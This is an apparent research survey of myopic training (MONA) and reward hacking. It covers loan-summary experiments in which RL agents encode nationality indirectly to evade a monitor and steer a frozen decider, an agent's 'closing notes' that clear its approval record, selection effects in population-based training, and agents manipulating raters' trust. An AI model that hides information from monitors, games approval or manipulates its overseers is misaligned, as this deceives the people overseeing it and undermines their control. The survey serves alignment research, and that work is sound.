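In their Loan Applications experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes. An agent reads an application for a $5,000 loan, writes a summary of the factors that matter, and then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. The summary has much the same role as an approval record, because the agent writes it in its first action and the second reward depends on it. A monitor, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalises any reference to nationality in the summary.

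The researchers generated the applications so that using nationality would increase an agent's reward. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of these labels and assigned each applicant's nationality according to the final label. Comparing income with expenses therefore gives the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always does. A decision receives +1 if it agrees with the label and −1 if it does not. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that uses it can reach 1.

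Across five random seeds per method, ordinary RL exceeded the best score possible without using nationality, while MONA roughly matched it. Both kinds of agent almost never triggered the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced the ordinary RL agents' reward but left the MONA agents' reward about the same. Ordinary RL had taught its agents to pass nationality on to the second step indirectly, through the way they wrote their summaries.

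The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary RL agent still passed nationality on indirectly instead of stating it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The incentive to pass it on came from the reward for the loan decision, which ordinary RL credited to the summary.

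In another version, the researchers kept single-step training but changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Hacking returned even though the agent could not coordinate with its future self, since a different model made the decision. The agents learned to write summaries that didn't explicitly mention nationality but led the frozen model to use it. As before, changing the nationality changed the decisions.

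This is the most direct evidence that a one-step horizon is not enough to prevent multi-step incentives. The agent never received credit for its own later steps, yet it learned to influence a later decision because the result of that decision was part of its immediate reward. The evidence comes from a single artificial task and a small model from 2024, and the labels guaranteed that hidden information would be rewarded. It shows that the incentive can return this way, but gives little idea of how often it would in ordinary office work.

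A follow-up analysis partly explains why freezing the second model did not help. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen model and compared its rewards with those from the agents' own decisions. Early in ordinary RL training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent, so the hack relied on how a model already responded to the summaries without further training. The agent became much better than the frozen model at extracting the hidden information only later in training.

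The same approach can work on an overseer whose scoring rule never changes. If the rule clears the record after every closing note, the agent can benefit from that rule without the overseer's cooperation. Many process reward models have a related weakness when a developer uses them as a source of approval. They learn from success counts, so a high score is a forecast based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues exclude several such methods of generating step scores automatically.

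### Approval learned from labelled trajectories

Heath tested learned forecasts in Camera Dropbox by replacing exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on individual moves from sampled trajectories. One predicts the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it belongs to a hack. Approval for a move is the first probability minus the second. Some versions also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match observed frequencies.

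The best run with learned approval had a one-step horizon and showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. None of Heath's other settings for learned approval brought back strong hacking either, including some with a four-step horizon.

These results are hard to interpret because the training runs were so short. Heath trained each agent for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best run used 1,536 steps, or about 30 episodes if each lasts the full 50 steps. Most settings also used a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything cannot hack. The runs therefore show that the learned approval failed to train a competent agent in this many steps, but they do not show whether a competent agent would hack.

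This kind of classifier also contains a forecast, because its labels depend on how whole trajectories turned out. The forecast discourages hacking only if the labeller can recognise a hack. Hacks are easy to recognise in Camera Dropbox, but not in the cases MONA is intended for.

Suppose an overseer labels office trajectories using the approval record. A closing note followed by an approved report would look like intended behaviour, so the classifier would learn to give closing notes high approval. Longer training would reinforce the notes more reliably. Heath's proposed runs at the original budget would therefore be more informative if they also included overseers who mislabel some hacks.

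### Judges who see the rest of the trajectory

An overseer could avoid forecasting by waiting until the episode ends and then judging how much each action contributed. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what this hindsight adds. Six models that return a choice or a score instead of text, including a commercial model called JEV, judged recorded actions in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Some judgments used only the prefix, meaning everything up to the action, and others used the whole trajectory with any explicit success label removed.

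Hindsight helped the judges recognise preparatory actions. In one task, an agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first puts the cold mug in the cabinet, then takes it out, heats it and puts it back. Given only the prefix, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole trajectory, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. At other points where an agent had to choose between an easy subgoal and one that had to come first, hindsight raised JEV's average score for the first action of a successful continuation from 0.41 to 0.59. This average rose for all six judges.

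Seeing only the immediate result of an action can make a judgment of it worse. When JEV was given only the immediate result of putting the cold mug in the cabinet, its score for that action rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Shah suggests that an overseer should see the state immediately after each action. This would help with a wrong click, whose effect is visible at once, but putting the mug in the cabinet looked more successful immediately afterwards than it did by the end.

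The wording of the question also mattered. Liu and colleagues asked either whether the task would succeed after an action or whether the action had helped. With the whole trajectory visible, actions that completed a subgoal scored on average only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when the question was about success, because every action in a trajectory shares the same outcome. The gap was 0.36 when the question was whether the action had helped.

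Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) by adding JEV's scores to the advantage that GRPO computes from the outcome of the whole attempt. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated shopping site.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome, plus "will it succeed?" from the prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
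| Outcome, plus "did it help?" from the prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome, plus "will it succeed?" with hindsight | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome, plus "did it help?" with hindsight | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The question about helping with hindsight gave the best results in both environments. When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks, so a judge can teach a task that it performs badly. This is encouraging for human overseers, who may also find it easier to explain why a step was useful than to predict that it would be.

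The same ability makes hindsight risky as a reward when the agent can influence its record. Opening a microwave achieves nothing alone but makes a later success possible, and the closing note works the same way. A judge who sees the note, the Clear record and an approved report can reasonably conclude that the note helped. If a developer uses that judgment as the note's reward, single-step training reinforces the note for what happened afterwards. A judge who traces the salary figures from the files to the report would give the note a low score. Hindsight is therefore safest when the judge can recognise the leak, and it doesn't protect against a hack that the judge mistakes for success.

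Farquhar and colleagues discuss this trade-off in response to a proposal to show overseers the simulated results of an AI's answers. Such feedback can reduce sycophancy, a single-step hack, because an answer that pleased the user may look worse once its consequences are clear. But it also allows multi-step hacks that produce impressive results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

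Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this choice need not reduce performance much. On both benchmarks, the better of the two prefix-only signals scored within four percentage points of hindsight and well above training on outcomes alone. This is only indirect evidence about MONA, because every training run kept the advantage for the whole attempt. That advantage may have supplied some of the foresight that the prefix-only judge lacked, so removing it could widen the gap with hindsight.

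## When selection acts on whole policies

A developer who trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest total approval can end up with an agent that writes closing notes to clear its record. This can happen even if the developer keeps forecasts out of approval and reinforces each action only for its own score. No update gives the note credit for the report that follows it, but the total includes both scores, so selection favours the version that writes the note.

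### Comparing versions by their totals

Suppose two versions of the agent in the salary example both send reports when the record is Clear. When it is Flagged, one version works and the other writes a closing note. From a Flagged start, the note-writer receives a total approval of 3 over two steps and the worker receives 2, so a developer who compares totals keeps the note-writer. Over 20 steps, the note-writer's mean approval is 2.85 per step and the worker's is 1.

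Even a rare note-writing habit raises the score noticeably. Over 20 steps, a version that writes a note in 2% of its Flagged steps earns 26.4 on average, and one that does so in 5% earns 33.7. The developer sees a version that scores a third higher than the honest worker, but can't tell from the score that there is a leak. Single-step training gradually makes notes rarer, so the checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) with the highest mean approval may be one saved before training removed the habit.

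Developers compare whole policies in several ways. In a hyperparameter search, they repeat the training with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the settings that score best, which affects the policy only indirectly. Choosing a checkpoint selects the policy itself, but usually only once. Population-based training (PBT) selects policies repeatedly. It trains many learners in parallel, and after a fixed number of steps it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to the copies' settings and continues training. A behavior that raises a learner's score in one round is therefore present in more learners at the start of the next.

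The check on the first step's advantage does not detect this, because every update still passes it and MONA's control-incentive theorem still holds. To find the problem, a developer would have to raise the reward for a report from 3 to 300, repeat the whole procedure (including the choice between versions), and see whether notes become more common.

### A prisoners' dilemma against the agent's past self

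*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the closest experiment to this situation. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner changes the distribution of its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

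Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would acquire the behaviour, and "hidden" if it still would not. In these terms, single-step training hides the incentive to manage the approval record but does not remove it, and a later change to the training procedure can reveal it.

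In their main test, an agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Because the discount factor is 0, the agent should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here. Like the closing note, it gives up some reward now to get a better record for the next step. The record is a single yes-or-no entry that the agent cannot see. The policy has one adjustable number, which sets the probability of defecting.

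Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm that makes actions more likely according to the reward they bring. These agents almost always passed the test. When the researchers added PBT on top of REINFORCE, with the same rewards and discount factor, many agents learned to cooperate.

In tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, failures were more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. Shorter intervals give selection more chances to act, and a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner whose cooperation has been rewarded. PBT produced much cooperation only when the population was large and the intervals were short. These results offer some reassurance to a developer who compares three or four checkpoints once, but much less to one who automates the comparison and repeats it throughout training.

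In these runs, PBT judged each learner by its reward at the last step of the interval, not by the sum of its rewards. A habitual cooperator still did better, earning 0 where a habitual defector earned −1/2. This is because each learner's own previous action had determined the record for that last step. A developer who judges checkpoints by a single step's approval has the same problem if each checkpoint produced the record it is working with.

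A second test produced the same pattern in prediction. A learner had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners with ordinary training guessed as intended, while those in large populations under PBT often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict.

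To find out why PBT had this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the policy to increase the sum of the last *T* rewards. The agents now cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1. The reward table explains why a longer interval matters. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating costs 1/2 at each of the *T* steps and gains 1 at every step after the first, so the sum changes by

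(*T* − 1) − *T*/2 = *T*/2 − 1

This is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two, and positive for three or more, so the outer loop has a longer horizon than the updates inside it.

### Cooperation without a longer horizon

PBT also produced cooperation when *T* was 1, which a longer horizon cannot explain, because every learner took just one step between rounds of selection. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, because its previous action was cooperative, and PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because it inherits the cooperative previous action of the learner it replaced. The original defector's previous action is now a defection, so it earns −1/2 and PBT replaces it with a copy of the other defector. If the example continues for one more step, both defectors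 earn −1/2 because neither has a cooperative previous action any longer. The cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins replacing the defectors.

The proposed explanation is that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so cooperation correlates with a good record and a higher reward. An algorithm that compares average rewards without accounting for the record may credit the current action with the effect of the previous one.

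Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation with Q-learning and no outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate is the average reward the agent has received for that action. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but it explores at random in 10% of steps.

Let *p* be the probability that the previous action was the same as the current one. The average rewards are then

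- for cooperating: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = *p* − 1
- for defecting: *p* × (−1/2) + (1 − *p*) × 1/2 = 1/2 − *p*

Cooperation looks better when *p* − 1 > 1/2 − *p*, or *p* > 3/4. If the two actions are unrelated, *p* is 1/2 and defecting looks better, at 0 compared with −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that spends half its time in each habit, and breaks from the current habit in 5% of steps, has a *p* of about 0.9.

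Krueger and colleagues show five runs in their main results, and in three of them the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Ten of the full set of 30 runs ended this way. All of them needed a special start, with a good record and one artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting after a defection. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. The runs prove that correlation alone can produce the behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often it would.

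An agent avoids this mistake if its state includes the record, as in the product of environment and reward machine, because it then keeps separate estimates for each record. After a defection, defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns −1. After cooperation, defecting earns 1/2 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns 1/2 more in both cases, whatever the value of *p*. Cooperation looked better only because the averages mixed the two cases in different proportions.

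The cooperating agents had not settled on cooperation. If an agent did settle on it and defected only when exploring, 5% of the time, its record would be good 95% of the time whichever action it took next. Defecting would then average 0.45 and cooperating −0.05, and the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this. It would switch to defecting, earn −1/2 at most steps, and go back to cooperating once its estimate for defecting had dropped. The recorded estimates fit this cycle. In the cooperating runs, the estimates for the two actions stayed close together at around −0.07, while in the other runs they settled near −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation still persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues have not proved that it would last indefinitely.

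*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general theory of such cases. It covers problems in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Once the predictor has acted, taking the $1,000 as well as the box always brings more money, but agents whose policy is to take only the box end up richer.

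The prisoners' dilemma against a past self has the same structure. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *c* each time. On average, cooperating earns *c* − 1, defecting earns *c* − 1/2, and the policy earns (*c* − 1)/2. Defecting is better than cooperating by 1/2 for every value of *c*, yet the policy earns most when *c* is 1. A method that compares actions therefore favours defection, while a method that compares policies favours cooperation, and better optimisation in the inner loop will not remove this disagreement.

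Bell and colleagues prove that a Q-learning-style learner can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action the agent takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. Their proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions it rates highest. In the prisoners' dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect every time. They also show that in some problems a learner never converges to any policy, although the share of time it spends on each action may still settle. The cooperating runs looked much like this, but the theorem does not strictly apply to them because those agents never stopped exploring.

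The threshold of 3/4 depends on the rewards. If a good record adds *b* to the current score, and the action that keeps the record good costs *k*, that action looks better when

(2*p* − 1) × *b* > *k*

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 1/2, this gives 3/4 again. If the record matters more, with *b* = 10 and *k* = 1, a *p* of just over 0.55 is enough. Comparing whole policies over a long episode requires only that *b* is greater than *k*, with no need for correlation. Both mechanisms are therefore stronger when the overseer's approval depends heavily on the record, as it should after a serious warning.

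Overseers can also reward an action for what it suggests about the agent rather than for what it causes. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise an overseer's score, and distinguishes the agent's reasoning about which action to choose from the overseer's reasoning about what that action is worth. Suppose careful agents write more closing notes than careless ones. An overseer who treats a note as evidence of a careful agent may score it highly, even though writing the note makes nothing safer. Single-step training will then reinforce note-writing without any comparison between policies.

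### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner revisits a copy before the next round. When a learner improves a record, the next learner to use that copy therefore gets the benefit.

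The two versions of the office agent show how this changes selection. Both tasks start with a Flagged record, and the ranking of the two versions reverses after the first step.

| Task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | note-writer writes a note, 0 | worker sends a report, 3 |
| B | worker works, 1 | note-writer writes a note, 0 |

The worker now earns 4 and the note-writer 0, so selection removes the note-writer. The salary figures still leave the company in task A, because the worker also sends reports when the record is Clear. Context swapping changes which version survives, but it does not prevent leaks during training.

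In the prediction test and the prisoners' dilemma, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen in agents trained without an outer loop. With Q-learning, no agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Some cooperation remained when populations were small and selection was frequent, reaching 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

It failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, and a small neural network chose the top article by predicting what the reader would click. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the service showed them, and how often they came back depended on how much the top article interested them. These changes would have occurred with any recommender, and Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether selection made them larger.

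They trained 20 recommenders at a time and ran 20 trials with and without selection, which was based on accuracy and happened every ten steps. To keep the comparison simple, PBT copied the better recommenders without changing their settings. Selection raised accuracy faster. It also changed readers' interests sooner and further, and shifted the mix of readers faster, usually until only one type was left. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. Weak learners may not be able to exploit an incentive that stronger learners will, so a developer who tests a selection procedure on a weak model may conclude too early that the procedure is safe.

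Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes that selection caused, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting. All the copies began with the same readers, but the copies diverged, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another.

Office tasks also diverge as agents work on them. After ten steps, one agent has drafted half a report and another has searched an inbox, so swapping them would make each take over work it did not start. A language model can read the transcript of that work, which the simulated recommender could not do, so swapping might hurt its performance less. But swapping would also make the comparison less informative. Developers compare totals to learn which version can finish a long job, and they get little evidence of that from a version that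 never stays with one job.

### What carries over to language models

The longer-horizon mechanism should carry over to language models, because it requires only versions that treat the record differently and a comparison that counts the approval they receive later. The correlation mechanism is less likely to carry over intact, because the agents in the prisoners' dilemma could not see their record, while a language-model agent usually has it in the transcript. The risk remains when the training algorithm leaves the record out of its calculations, as it does when it matches actions by step number alone.

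The strength of this selection is harder to judge. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 single-parameter policies that started out very different from one another. Few developers could train a thousand copies of a large model, and checkpoints from the same run tend to resemble each other. Selection also can't spread note-writing unless some version of the model writes a note in the first place.

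Selection may also keep a policy that is not the best one for any single copy. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies that all face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

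The result depends on all the copies sharing the same luck and on failure eliminating a copy. PBT selects less harshly, since it replaces only the lowest-scoring fifth. A developer who discards every version that fails the latest evaluation comes closer to the model, and could keep a habit that lowers the average score because it lets some versions pass a rare test.

Brennan and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent that has learned a rule of conduct later trains in a setting that rewards only finished tasks. Each exposure to that setting pushes the agent back towards finishing tasks. If the agent learns from all its past experience, a habit built on twice as much experience takes twice as many exposures to reverse, but an agent with a limited memory loses the habit more easily. By analogy, good approval early in training might slow the effect of selecting by task scores without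 stopping it. Brennan and colleagues used small neural networks in their experiments and do not claim that language models learn the same way.

A behaviour can also spread through training although nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that each member of the population either has or lacks, and does not acquire or lose along the way,

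change in the average = covariance of ω and *s*

Here *s* is 1 for members with the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which selection multiplies a member's share of the population. For example, four of an agent's ten versions might write closing notes. If PBT deletes two versions that don't write notes and duplicates two that do, ω is 0 for the deleted versions, 2 for the duplicated ones, and 1 for the other six. The covariance of *s* and ω is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the share of versions that write notes rises from 40% to 60%. The rise is the same whether the notes caused the high scores or the best versions just happened to write them.

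Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to a single model during RL, treating the model's possible answers as the population. They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but they made a second trait more common among good answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread along with quality. When they made the trait more common among poor answers, it declined.

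The researchers then trained a half-billion-parameter language model to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, they measured how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model. The effect was near zero when the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of the three runs did. The totals predicted by the Price equation were within 0.016 of the measured changes.

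This second experiment is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the simulation, where the trait had no effect on reward. With four options, following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so sycophancy helped earn reward during training. The equation explains changes between two checkpoints after the fact, and Soubki and colleagues do not offer it as a way to forecast them.

Hitchhiking could bring back the closing note under exact single-step training if the agent has an approval record. In the arithmetic experiment, each answer was a single step with its own reward, so the trait could spread without credit from later steps. Suppose each of an agent's steps can include both a piece of work and a note, and its best work tends to come with a note. An overseer who scores only the work would still reinforce the notes, and each note would clear the record. Single-step training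 has always allowed such accidents, but the correlation between notes and good work makes this one more likely than it would be by chance. As before, raising the reward for later reports would distinguish this accident from selection by total approval.

Soubki and colleagues suggest measuring unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. Both steps require the developer to know which traits to look for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

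Neither the prisoners' dilemma experiment nor the arithmetic experiment involved a language-model agent whose overseer remembers its earlier steps. A direct test would train a population of such agents with exact single-step updates. It would then select among half of them by total approval and among the other half at random, and count the closing notes in each half.

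## Overseers that learn between episodes and agents that reason about training

An overseer can carry more than a log entry from one task to the next. A company may retrain its reward model every month on transcripts of the agent's past work, and a manager who has read fifty tidy closing notes may start to skim later reports. In both cases, the agent's actions change how the overseer will score future tasks.

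### A reward function the agent can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the reward function itself as something the agent can affect. Their dynamic-reward model has the usual states and actions, plus a set of conditions, Θ, that the person giving the rewards may be in. A condition θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a rater who grows trusting has moved from one θ to another. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and a single rule governs how the situation and the person change together:

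*p*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Adding θ to the state resembles taking the product of an environment and a reward machine, with θ in place of the machine state. But unlike the states of a reward machine, the values of θ don't have meanings chosen by a designer, because nobody designs the rater. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state also doesn't settle which value of θ should be used to judge an action when two values lead to different judgments.

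In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores further exposure at 100. Suppose the system counts the score Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing earns 0. Repeated exposure then totals 0 over two steps and 100 over three, so any system with a horizon longer than two steps will convert him.

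The same arithmetic applies to a rater in an office. Suppose a careful rater gives 1 for a step of ordinary work. The agent can instead use a step to send a reassuring message, which earns 0 but makes the rater permanently trusting, so each later step of the same work earns 1.5. Over *H* steps, working throughout earns *H*, while sending the message first earns 1.5(*H* − 1), which is more when *H* is at least 4.

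Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite problems with two reward functions, deterministic transitions, and an irreversible change from the first reward function to the second. They compare two long-run averages of reward per step, with each step scored by the reward function the person has at the time. The first is an average that some policy can earn after the change, and the second is the highest average that any policy can earn without ever causing it. If the first is higher, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. In the office example, the averages are 1.5 and 1. The condition doesn't include the reward lost by sending the message, because the gains over a long enough horizon outweigh any one-time loss.

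### An effect on the overseer and an incentive to cause it

An agent that does honest, careful work will also make its rater more trusting. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the reward if the person's θ develops differently under it than under a policy that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the reward. This second definition is meant to capture a reason for the effect that the first describes.

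Their second definition is broader than the control incentive in MONA's theorem. Suppose the rater enjoys reassurance and gives the message 1.2 instead of 0. A single-step agent now sends it, because 1.2 is more than 1, and the rater becomes trusting. Every optimal policy does this, so Carroll and colleagues would find an incentive for influence. Everitt and colleagues would find no control incentive, because the agent would earn its 1.2 whether or not the rater's trust changed. The narrower definition is useful for identifying what training rewards, and the broader one for recognizing that the company's rater will stop being careful.

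Carroll and colleagues argue that a short horizon rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon, and removes the incentive for influence whose benefits come late. But it also keeps the agent from accounting for the later harms of influence. In their example, clickbait gets a recommender more engagement now but makes users distrust its recommendations afterwards. A one-step recommender always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

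The timing of the judgement matters as much as the horizon. The system gets −100 if Bob scores the first exposure as the person he was before it, but 100 if he scores it afterwards, as a believer. In the second case, a system with a horizon of one step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training language models from human feedback, in which annotators judge a response after reading it. Judging after exposure is the human counterpart of an overseer who updates the record before scoring the step.

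Scoring everything by the person's original condition can lock that condition in. If Bob already believed the theories when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Periodic retraining may not help, since Bob would state the same preferences each time. A company has the same problem if it retrains its reward model on ratings from a manager who has stopped reading the reports.

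### Retraining on the agent's own transcripts

Retraining creates a path from one episode to the next:

action in episode *k* → transcript → retrained overseer → rewards in episode *k* + 1

Single-step training does not use the rewards of episode *k* + 1 to reinforce an action in episode *k*, so it gives the agent no incentive to write transcripts that will make the next overseer more lenient. Ordinary RL usually does not pass credit between episodes either, in which case it also does not create this incentive. An outer loop that selects agents across several rounds of retraining could create the incentive under either method.

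The overseer can still drift when the agent has no incentive to influence it. In the closing-note example, an agent that writes a note in 2% of its Flagged steps will write at least one in about 64% of episodes with 50 steps. Suppose the company trains a new reward model on these transcripts, and the model learns to associate notes with normal, acceptable work. If the new approval for a note is twice the share of transcripts that contain one, a note scores 1.28, more than the 1 for ordinary work, and single-step training starts to reinforce it. The next batch of transcripts contains more notes, so the score rises further. Random behaviour from the first month has become the standard in the second, although training never reinforced a note for its effect on the overseer.

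A developer can prevent this drift by retraining only on independently checked transcripts, or by keeping the first overseer's scores for comparison. The usual check on the update rule would not detect it, because every update is single-step.

### Ending the episode before influence can pay

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose nearly the opposite of MONA's design. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) maximises its total reward over a whole episode, so "myopic" here refers to one episode rather than one step. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator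 starts it.

Anything the agent might arrange in the outside world through the operator can therefore happen only after its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining money or power there would not raise any reward it is maximising. For the same reason, it gains nothing from a change in the operator's opinions that lasts until the next episode.

Nothing restrains a BoMAI agent inside the room. If the operator scored by the closing-note rule, an agent with 20 steps would write one note and then 19 reports, because that would score 57 instead of 20. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They think people can notice and repair this failure. If a solution turns out to be faulty, the operators can return with more knowledge of the problem, ask for a new proposal in one episode, and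 ask for the best argument against it in the next. The overseer's learning between episodes is part of this remedy.

The room alone does not guarantee the safety result, because the agent has to learn a model of the world from experience, and two models may fit that experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters, while in the other it is the number stored in a certain memory cell, which somebody might alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent cannot tell from its data which model is right, and an agent that believed the second would have a reason to persuade the operator to tamper. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram do not by themselves show that the agent will behave well. The same caution applies to MONA's theorem, which also rests on such a diagram.

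Their solution penalises models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a prior weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, with β between 0 and 1. The proof then relies on these assumptions:

- the true environment is among the models the agent considers, to which the intelligence results add that the human mentor's policy is among the policies it considers;
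- any sufficiently accurate model in which this episode's actions affect its rewards by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true one;
- nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The second assumption is plausible, since tracking the room and the world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Cohen and colleagues support it by noting that successful agents on a public set of benchmark tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this evidence is only loosely related. The first assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

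The office agent could not work in a sealed room, since its job is to send emails and open files. The two designs also differ in which incentives they remove. Ending the episode means the agent gains nothing by influencing anyone after the last reward, but it leaves every incentive within the episode in place. Single-step training also removes the incentives between steps, but the overseer then has to supply all the foresight.

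### Ngo's objections to myopic training

The incentives discussed so far all come from rewards, but a model may also manage its record because of goals it already has. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that training each action only on the approval it receives does little to prevent such goals and has major drawbacks.

A drawback of myopic training is that the supervisor must predict an action's consequences instead of waiting to see them. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if people had needed to understand the merit of each of its moves before training it. The supervisor has to be more capable than the agent, perhaps much more.

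Ngo also showed that any approval function *M*(*s*, *a*) has an ordinary reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal over a long horizon:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (highest *M* available in *s*′)

With γ = 0.9, ordinary work from a Flagged record gets a converted reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a closing note gets 0 − 2.7 = −2.7. An ordinary RL agent trained on these rewards would avoid the closing note, just as the single-step agent does. Ngo reasoned that if the two set-ups favour the same behaviour, they also favour the same kinds of thinking, and an agent that plans far ahead may do well in both. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and states that limiting the time span an agent cares about does not rule out deception.

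The formula is correct, but it can also support the opposite interpretation. The converted reward avoids the hack only because it subtracts the full value of the Clear record from the reward for the note that produces it. A designer writing a reward directly would have to know about the reset rule to include that subtraction. Single-step training leaves out the record's value even if nobody has noticed that the record is valuable.

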